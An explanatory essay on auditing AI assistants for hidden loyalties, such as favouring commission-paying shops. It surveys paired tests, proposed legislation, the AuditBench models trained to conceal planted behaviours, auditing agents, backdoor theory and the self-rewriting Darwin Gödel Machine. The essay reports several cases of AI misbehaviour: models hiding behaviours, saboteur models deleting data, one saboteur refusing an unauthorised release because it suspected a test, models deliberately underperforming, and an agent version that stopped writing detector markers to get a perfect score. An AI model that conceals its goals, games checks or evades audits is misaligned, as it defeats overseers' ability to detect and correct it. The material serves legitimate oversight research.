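This test works only if someone can remove the conflict of interest. If the conflict comes from a line in the instructions, deleting that line is enough. But if the provider rewarded the model for completed purchases during training, the copies with and without the line would both have the resulting preference, and the test would miss it. The tester would then need a version trained without that reward, or the methods auditors use to look for loyalties hidden in a model's weights.

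### Why the bookkeeper can't run the test herself

The bookkeeper can't switch off her provider's commissions, so she can't get the commission-free order that each pair needs. She also buys too little to finish the test in a reasonable time. To get a p-value below 0.05, she would need at least six changed choices, even if all of them went towards the sponsored item. If the choice changes in two pairs out of five, as in the example, that takes about 15 pairs, or 30 orders. At six toner orders a year, this would take five years, and by then the prices, the shops and probably her printer would have changed. She could add orders for paper and office chairs, but those purchases are less comparable.

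Personalisation also complicates the test. If she makes the same request twice, the assistant may still have the first order in memory when it handles the second. Two people with separate accounts would avoid this, but they would have different histories and perhaps different apparent incomes, and those differences alone can affect the recommendation.

Suppose a shop starts paying commission in June, halfway through her test, and the provider replaces the model in the same month. If the shop's share of her orders then rises, her records can't show which change was responsible. Maier and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4o. It recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of their trials, whereas the original results implied about 71%. They think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had changed the model behind the name. The two figures were calculated somewhat differently, so an update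 may explain only part of the gap.

Test software can introduce even larger errors. Maier and colleagues used a second language model to grade the answers, and at first they gave it too little space to finish. With that error, they measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, while the original study had suggested about 65%.

Professional auditors can control more of the test conditions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh browser profile for each chatbot request, stayed logged out, and sent the same question to the website and the API a fraction of a second apart. The website and API versions of ChatGPT still shared, on average, only 12% of the source websites they displayed, and the two versions of Gemini shared 15%. Paired tests are easiest to run through the API, but an auditor can't assume that shoppers on the website get the same recommendations.

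Staying logged out also removes the personalisation that an auditor may want to study. A provider could solve this by copying the accounts of users who consent. The auditor would then run each request on two identical copies at the same time, one with the commission and one without.

### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. The software can't bear such a duty, because it isn't a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. They also doubt that courts would apply existing agency law to the companies, since that law expects the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They therefore call for legislation with at least four obligations:

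- Companies disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
- They don't steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
- They get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

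Disclosure is on the list, but Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that it isn't enough. It helps people who have the time and skill to assess it and who have alternatives. Someone who delegates a purchase may never see the options that the agent passed over. The experiment with warning labels on sycophantic chatbots gives this some support, because the labels lowered trust without reliably changing the chatbot's influence. But the comparison-table result suggests that users who know about a conflict and know what to ask for can sometimes protect themselves.

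One objection to the duty is its cost to users. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, expects duties of this kind to push providers away from advertising based on users' behaviour and towards subscriptions or flat fees. Some users might prefer a free assistant with a slight bias. At two orders a month, the $1.80 in the example adds up to about $43 a year, which may be less than a subscription.

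Disloyalty is harder to detect when the user's request is vague. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The agent may have been disloyal, or it may have misunderstood what she meant by "good". A paired test would compare the booking with the one the same agent would have made without a commercial tie. This can establish whether the tie affected the booking, but not what counts as a good hotel.

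Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that lawsuits by users would not be enough to enforce the duty, because users don't see the breach and each loses little. A loss of $1.80 on one order is too small to sue over, but the same bias would cost users $18 million over ten million orders. A regulator that could inspect the provider's records would have a reason to act and a way to detect the bias. They propose starting with sectors that already have such duties, like healthcare and finance, so toner orders would not be covered at first.

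### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the United States Senate would cover shopping agents directly. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026 (Senator Warner's office, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation*, 2026). He introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The Stanford brief was therefore out of date when it still called the bill a draft in late August. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as pending in committee, so none of its duties are law yet.

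*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft from Senator Warner's office, gives people the right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The agent may not manage a user's purchases in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It also may not cause foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. A company can't use its terms of service to make users give up these protections.

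The wording may not cover commissions, because they benefit the company behind the software, which the draft calls the "provider", and the draft defines the custodial user agent as the software itself. The bans on foreseeable harm and unexpected conduct might still apply to a biased purchase, but a rule that named the provider would be clearer.

*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, mentions contextual advertising and perhaps affiliate links, which pay commissions, as sources of income that would remain acceptable provided that the agent doesn't put its own interests above the consumer's. To enforce that condition, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would oversee the law, would have to find out whether a link had changed the agent's choice.

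The bill's effect on Alexa for Shopping is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill assumes people will get their agents from third parties. Companies would have to register before their agents could use the interfaces that platforms open to outsiders, but Amazon's own assistant may not need such an interface inside Amazon's app. The bill could still help the bookkeeper by letting her send an independent agent to Amazon. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* suggests that such agents could find people the best deals and help them avoid manipulative design.

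The draft also requires agents to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request, except for records she has told the agent to delete. The bookkeeper could look up which shop got her toner order. But the clause doesn't mention the products the agent rejected, the commission on each, or the version of the model and memory in use. An auditor would need all of these to reconstruct the choice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to find or write technical standards for auditable records, which could include these details. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't make registration depend on following NIST's standards.

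If the FTC allowed it, a company could register by certifying itself. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certification body couldn't get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. An agent it approved would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. The FTC could remove companies that broke the rules from the register. It would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so small losses spread across many users could lead to a large penalty.

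Certification bodies would repeat their assessments periodically, but the registration clause doesn't require a new evaluation when the provider changes the model. An assistant that changed every week would go through about 25 versions in the 180 days allowed for the first evaluation.

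## What auditors found in AuditBench's 56 models

A paired shopping test can miss a preference that training has put into a model's weights. To find such a preference, an auditor has to examine the model itself, often without knowing what to look for. Researchers can measure how well auditors do this only by using models whose hidden behaviours they already know. In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released 56 such models, which they describe in *AuditBench* (2026). They gave each model a hidden behaviour, trained it not to admit to the behaviour, and had an automated investigator try to find it.

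### The models and the investigator

All 56 models started as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Between them they have 14 behaviours. Some appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, self-promotion and trying to make the user emotionally attached. Others appear only in a particular setting, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. A secret loyalty that shows only on certain topics is close to what the bookkeeper worries about, although none of the models takes commissions from shops.

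Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. To instil the behaviour, they trained half the models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaves this way.

Many of the models then confessed when asked, especially those trained on documents. The researchers collected these confessions and had a language model rewrite them so that they revealed nothing. The milder form of concealment training taught the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger form also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. Both forms made confessions much rarer, and the stronger form reduced them further.

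The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens and then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model checks whether any guess is right. The investigator does this 16 times for each of the 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, which makes 896 runs per set.

### How often the investigator succeeded

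With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It always kept the chat tools when the researchers gave it something extra:

| Tools | What the investigator can do | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | Write instructions and messages, and hold long conversations | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Give the model the start of a plain text, outside the chat format, and read how it continues | 58.0% |
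| User sampling with a helper | Make the model write the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Write the first words of the model's answer and let it carry on | 51.6% |
| Petri | Read reports on 50 test conversations already held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Compare normal answers with answers given while a tool pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

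The helper is a second language model that writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them and returns the results. Without it, the same three techniques succeeded in only about 35% of runs, no more than ordinary chat.

Honesty steering is one of five white-box tools. Another kind of steering pushes the model's activity towards the pattern that appears when it produces a confession. Sparse autoencoders split the activity into features that researchers can label, such as "AI governance". Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity. The logit lens shows which words a model ranks as most likely partway through its calculation.

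These tools helped on document-trained models with the milder concealment, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with the same concealment, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment. Across all 56 models these changes nearly cancel out, so the average white-box tool did about as well as ordinary chat.

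How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with mild concealment, and in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with strong concealment. On that hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion had the highest overall success rate, 58.0%, because it succeeded more than 80% of the time on document-trained models. It probably did well on them because continuing a plain text resembles how those models learned the behaviour. The overall rate implies that it succeeded only about 31% of the time on transcript-trained models.

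A provider that rewards an assistant for completed purchases is training it on behaviour rather than on documents describing that behaviour, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to the bookkeeper's case. However, AuditBench includes no models trained with rewards for sales.

### Why a useful tool may not help

Several tools produced good evidence, but the investigator failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found three reasons for it.

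The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it had that tool without a helper. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would have produced anyway.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's reports asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

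The investigator also sometimes saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's reports described this, but the investigator took it for sycophancy. Another model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders pointed to competitive programming and the format of its test cases, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles.

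An auditor who already suspects something specific avoids part of this problem. AuditBench's investigator had to think of the right hypothesis by itself, but the bookkeeper's auditor would start by asking about shops and commissions.

### What the success rates mean for a user

Every model in the benchmark hides something, and the investigator has this information, so it never has to decide that a model is clean. Wrong guesses don't lower its score either. The 58% success rate is therefore not the probability that an assistant is loyal when an audit finds nothing. If each successful list contains exactly one right guess, about 94 of every 100 guesses are wrong. Some of the wrong guesses may describe real quirks that the original Llama model already had and the researchers didn't remove.

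A real audit also has to work on models without hidden behaviors. Suppose that 10% of commercial assistants hide a preference for shops that pay the provider, and that an auditor flags 58% of those and 20% of the others. The 20% is invented, because AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Out of 1,000 assistants, the auditor would flag 58 that have the preference and 180 that don't, so only about one flag in four would be right. Of the 762 assistants not flagged, 42 would have the preference, so a clean result would lower the bookkeeper's estimate of the chance that an assistant has it from 10% to 5.5%. If the auditor caught only 22%, the average for the hardest models, a clean result would lower the estimate only to 9.8%.

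Repeating an audit helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because some behaviours are harder to find than others. Five independent attempts with a 35.5% chance each would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. It found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 14 with activation oracles, so switching tools can help more than many repetitions with the same one.

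The figures could also understate what auditors can do. Stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 were already available when the benchmark came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better investigators to need less help with their tools. People may also do better. In an earlier exercise cited in the AuditBench paper, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. An agent that Anthropic built for a similar game won 42% of the time, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

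On the other hand, these behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. The researchers deliberately added each behaviour through brief extra training, which tends to leave readable traces in a model's internal activity. A preference that builds up gradually over long training may be more diffuse.

### Getting a model to describe itself

AuditBench's models had been trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to undo that training without knowing what the behaviours were. The researchers trained hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. When they attached it to the AuditBench models, which it had not been trained on, the investigator's success rate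 rose to 59%. The next-best method in that comparison reached 53%, but text completion reaches 58.0% in AuditBench's revised results, so it is unclear how much of the adapter's lead would remain in a new comparison.

The adapter also makes models generate false statements. The models that Shenoy and colleagues examined include two that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of those two models' answers described this behavior or something like it, but so did 15.8% of the answers from AuditBench models that don't behave this way. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model deliberately does badly on tests.

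The bookkeeper would probably learn most from a different model in the same research, which was trained to exploit a reward model's errors and picked up 52 separate habits in the process. Its answers under questioning revealed 2 of these habits without the adapter and 16 with it. They never mentioned trying to get high reward-model scores, which was the purpose behind all the habits. Similarly, an auditor could get an assistant to reveal that it favors two particular shops and next-day delivery, and still not learn that the provider trained it on completed purchases.

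Other researchers try to read such things from a model's internal activity without asking the model anything. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found ways to reduce false claims from a tool that translates this activity into sentences. As they trained the tool, all their test results improved at first, but some of the auditing results got worse with further training.

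### Audits of released models

Some AI companies now run automated audits of their own models before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. According to the summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic runs about 2,300 test sessions on each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One language model acts as the investigator and another scores the answers on roughly 30 scales. If all 2,300 sessions were independent and none showed a failure, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate in such scenarios below about 0.13%. A service with a million similar conversations a day could still have up to about 1,300 failures daily.

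Anthropic has tested whether this kind of audit catches a model known to be bad. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which model was which had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

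The agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Unlike AuditBench, this test included clean models. He gave each of them less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur, though he saw some warning signs. The test's five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

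An audit can also find a fault in a model without preventing the harm it causes. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company says its earlier system cards had described both faults. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". In November, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively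 agreed with a "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2.

These ratings cover only catastrophic risks, so a model could deserve the best rating and still overcharge for toner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates misalignment that affects everything a model does from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It argues that the company's assessment is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment of the first kind, but lists as a limitation that some forms of the second may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A preference that appears only when a sponsor sells toner would be of the second kind.

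A model may also score well because it overlooked part of the scenario. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits with 16 scenarios, in which an auditing agent tested each model twenty times. Each scenario gave the model a task and a chance to weaken a control over itself unnecessarily. Several models got a perfect score in a scenario where they could have copied themselves elsewhere before a shutdown. In the transcripts reviewed for the report, these models hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so their scores are weak evidence of what they would do if they noticed.

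### When a model recognises a test

In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, an employee pressed one of the saboteur models to release another AI model without authorisation. Its reasoning trace included the possibility that this was a test, in which case refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for real sabotage later. The saboteur refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

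Researchers can estimate how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects an audit by suppressing that suspicion. Anthropic weakened the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and then repeated its automated audit. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, and there was little effect on the other tests, according to the system card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. So the ordinary audit had made the model look slightly better than it was. The estimate depends on having found the right activity, and altering it may change more than the model's suspicion.

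Auditors also search a model's reasoning trace for remarks about being tested, but this misses anything the model doesn't put into words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognizes tests, partly for this reason. It adds that the evaluator models come mostly from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its blind spots.

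Unlike an auditor's test sessions, the bookkeeper's toner orders are real, so her assistant has no test to detect. Comparing those orders with other shops' prices gives her evidence that the assistant can't distort by behaving well only during audits, although she has far fewer orders than an auditor has test sessions.

### Behaviours that no efficient test can find

Better tools and longer audits could improve on all these results, but only up to a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly changing its input. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval.

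They proved two claims about classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories:

- **With black-box access:** a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered version and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **With white-box access:** for certain simple kinds of model, no efficient tester can tell a version with a backdoor from a clean one, even after reading all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices that cryptographers also rely on, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

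"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved the assumptions, but online banking depends on similar ones. The white-box proof covers two simple training methods, one of which produces networks with a single hidden layer, and it doesn't cover large language models.

The theorem shows what a skilled and dishonest provider could do, not what providers usually do. A preference that an assistant picked up from training on completed purchases has no key, so it should show up in many ordinary orders. If somebody used a backdoor on the bookkeeper's orders, the results would appear in her purchase records, even if no test could have found the backdoor beforehand. But no audit that relies on testing can rule out such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest other defences, such as having the trainer prove that it correctly followed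 an agreed training procedure, including its random choices. That would take a lot of resources, and it works only when the client knows which procedure to ask for.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can work out the rule that sets the backdoor off. The defender still has to get those examples, and the paper treats discovering that a backdoor exists as a separate problem. The result gives little protection against a provider, who controls the whole training process.

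### Repeating an audit after an update

An audit result applies to the weights that the auditor tested. While checking their investigator's transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues found that many models with the stronger concealment sometimes continued past the end of an answer and generated the user's reply too. This happened because an average of 11.2% of the training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of an assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the paper's experiments. The retrained models had the same names and planted behaviours, but the researchers couldn't assume that the old success rates still applied.

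A provider that updates its model every month can't easily pay for a full audit each time. If it keeps a frozen copy of the version that passed, an auditor can give both versions the same scenarios and start with those where the answers differ. If the two behave alike in 1,100 of 1,150 scenarios, for example, the auditor can examine the other 50 closely and use the time saved to try new scenarios, in case the update changed something the old ones don't test.

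With white-box access, the auditor can also compare the versions directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two ways to do this for a model that has had extra training. The first is to subtract the old weights from the new and keep only the strongest pattern in the difference, to isolate the implanted behaviour. The second is to compare the probabilities the two versions give each possible next word, and exaggerate the differences until they show in the text.

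A third method tests whether a model has a specific suspected behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrained models on open examples of a behaviour, changing only a small share of the trainable weights. Models that already had a hidden tendency towards the behaviour learned it faster than models that didn't. This difference in speed distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unmodified model they came from, although the researchers had picked models whose behaviour was already fairly clear.

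The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had planted. One of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When Kane and colleagues retrained 5% of the adapter's weights, this behaviour reached 64% of the level it showed after full retraining. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find in the model. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

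An auditor of the bookkeeper's assistant could retrain the frozen copy and the updated version on examples of favouring a sponsor. If the updated version learned much faster, the auditor would have reason to look for a new preference. The auditor would need to suspect favouritism but wouldn't need to know which shop or product triggers it.

Comparing versions of a model works best for finding what an update added. If the first audit missed a preference, both versions have it and the comparison won't show it. Shenoy and colleagues found a similar weakness in their adapter. With it, models reported two behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers had added them after training the adapter, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the base model already had them. A provider that relies on comparisons would therefore still need occasional full audits.

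A higher score for the new version doesn't settle whether it is safer. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it did better on a set of tests somebody built. If the assistant has rewritten its notes or code since the last audit, the two versions may have identical weights, so the frozen copy would have to include those files as well.

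## The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code

An agent that rewrites its own code could check each change before adopting it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest version of this approach, the Gödel machine, a program that changes itself only after proving mathematically that the change is worth making. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system named after it, uses test scores instead of proofs. Its creators published the changes it made to its code, including one that cheated, so outsiders can study it more closely than most agents that edit themselves.

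### What a proof would guarantee

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave his imaginary machine two parts, a program that deals with the outside world and a program that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well things are going. A typical utility function adds up the rewards r that the machine can expect from now (t) until the end of its life (T):

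u = expected value of r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

The proof searcher tests possible rewrites, each paired with a candidate proof, until it finds a valid proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace the searcher itself.

While the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for rewrites, so it won't make a mediocre one if waiting for a better one has higher expected utility. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than planning any longer.

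Schmidhuber's later essay *2006* (2007) calls the goal an "arbitrary user-defined utility function", but the "user" is whoever sets up the machine. For a commercial assistant, that would be the provider. One of his sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits of the input are both 1. Suppose the provider's server sets those bits after every completed purchase. The machine might prove that it should always try a certain shop first, because that shop's checkout rarely fails. The proof could be correct even if the bookkeeper paid more for her toner. If the bits instead meant that she had got the lowest price, the same machine might prove that it should avoid the shop.

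If she checked the proof, she would therefore learn only that the rewrite raises r. She would also need to know what r measures and who controls the signal. The machine may change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. This keeps the original goal from drifting, whether it was hers or the provider's.

### Trusting an equally strong successor

Proofs run into another difficulty when an agent considers a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant makes a payment only if it can prove, using a formal system T, that the payment is safe. It is considering replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. It can't check the new version's future payments one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. It needs a general argument that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.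 To make that argument, it has to prove in T, for any statement S:

if T proves S, then S is true

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when it can already prove S. So if T could prove "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it could also prove that 1 = 2. A system that could prove such a sentence for every S would therefore prove everything, and its proofs of safety would be worthless. The assistant could still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

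Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A tiling agent approves successors much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to the abstract published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they found technical ways around the obstacle but no basic decision rule for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities.

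Later work has made some progress. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They argue that if the world rewards an agent only for what it does, not for how it is built, an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent settles everything in advance and never has to trust a later version of itself. They describe their results as sketches that are far from practical advice.

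The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its equals. An outside auditor could use stronger axioms to show that T's proofs are reliable, but would then have to trust those axioms.

Rice's theorem also limits what auditors can verify. It shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies related limits on checking a proposed change against the agent that would adopt it. Schmidhuber replied to Rice's theorem that it concerns infinitely many cases, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. These positions are compatible, because a checker may judge many particular rewrites correctly without being able to do so for every possible one.

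### How the 2025 system works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave up on proofs in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. For instance, a new testing tool designed for one setup may confuse a programming agent in another, even if the tool seems useful. Instead, they let the system try its changes and measured the results.

Their agent consists of Python code around a language model, and its job is to write and repair software. Since the agent is itself software, they assume that a better programmer will also be better at rewriting itself. The system repeats five steps:

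1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier versions. High scores raise a version's chances and having many children lowers them, but every version keeps some chance.
2. The parent's logs from earlier tests go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The new version takes a test of 10 programming tasks. If it passes, it gets 50 more, and the strongest candidates on one of the two benchmarks go on to 200 in total.
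5. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The main experiments ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new version. The language model's weights stayed frozen, so the system could change only the code around the model, including its prompts and tools. It also could not change the process that chose parents and maintained the archive. The researchers therefore decided what feedback the agent got, which is r in the formula of Gao and colleagues.

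On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent started with tools that could only display or overwrite a whole file. It added tools to view selected lines and replace specific text. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best one.

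Some of these improvements carried over to conditions the system had never trained for. The best SWE-bench version scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. Improvements carried over less well from Polyglot to SWE-bench, where the best Polyglot version scored 24.5% and the original agent scored 20.0%.

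These results are good evidence that the agent became a better programmer. They provide little evidence about whether it became more honest or more careful, because the system selected versions based on how well they solved programming tasks.

### Invented test results and missing markers

When a conversation grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests on a piece of web software had all passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why they were so quick, although no test had run. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, the agent later relied on such logs and concluded that its changes had passed.

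The researchers then ran a separate experiment to see whether the system could correct this behavior in itself. They ran it for 150 iterations and scored each version of the system on three tasks. A version could earn up to one point for not inventing tool calls and, if it invented none, a second point for actually using tools.

To detect made-up tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log around every real call. When the model imitated a call in plain text, it tended to copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the call was fake.

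Version 96 scored 1.67 out of 2. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting tool calls from the text when no tool had run. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original code, but it had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector found nothing because the model had no markers to copy.

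The change looks like routine tidying. The agent replaced the marked entries with a single structured record of the tool's name, input and result, and added a comment describing the new format as structured. A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for could easily have approved it.

The agent also may not have been trying to fool the detector. The researchers had hidden the checking code from it while it edited itself, because this kind of cheating happened more often when the agent could see that code. A mistake could have produced the same edit, and the perfect score would then have made the edited agent more likely to be chosen as a parent. Anyone relying on the score would be misled whether or not the edit was deliberate.

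The researchers caught the problem because the archive records each version's parent and its changes to the code. They could compare version 114 with its parent and see that the lines that wrote the markers were missing. Version 114 had only two changes in its history, so they had little to read. A personal assistant that edits itself every day would soon have hundreds of changes in its history.

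The record was also trustworthy because the agent didn't control it. The agent wrote its own test log and invented the results, but a fixed program that it couldn't edit maintained the archive. If the bookkeeper relied on her assistant's summary of its changes, she would have no better evidence than the agent had when it read its invented log. To check the changes, she would need the old and new code, saved by something the assistant can't edit, and someone who knows which lines matter.

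### Why the best score is too high

Even when no version cheats, choosing the one with the best score tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose a system produces 80 versions that can all solve exactly 50% of tasks, and tests each on 60 tasks. An average version solves 30, but luck moves the individual scores up and down. For one version, the standard deviation of the score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

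The best of 80 such scores lies on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore about 66%, although it is no better than the other 79. Longer tests shrink the error:

| Tasks per version | Standard deviation | Expected best score among 80 equal versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15.8 points | 86% |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 66% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 59% |
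| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 54% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench, from 20% to 50%, is too large to be luck alone. If 80 versions had all kept a true success rate of 20%, the best score on 200 tasks would have been about 27%. But the 50% figure may be somewhat high. On Polyglot, the winning version scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored almost the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the smaller set wasn't noticeably easier for it, and part of the winner's lead was probably luck.

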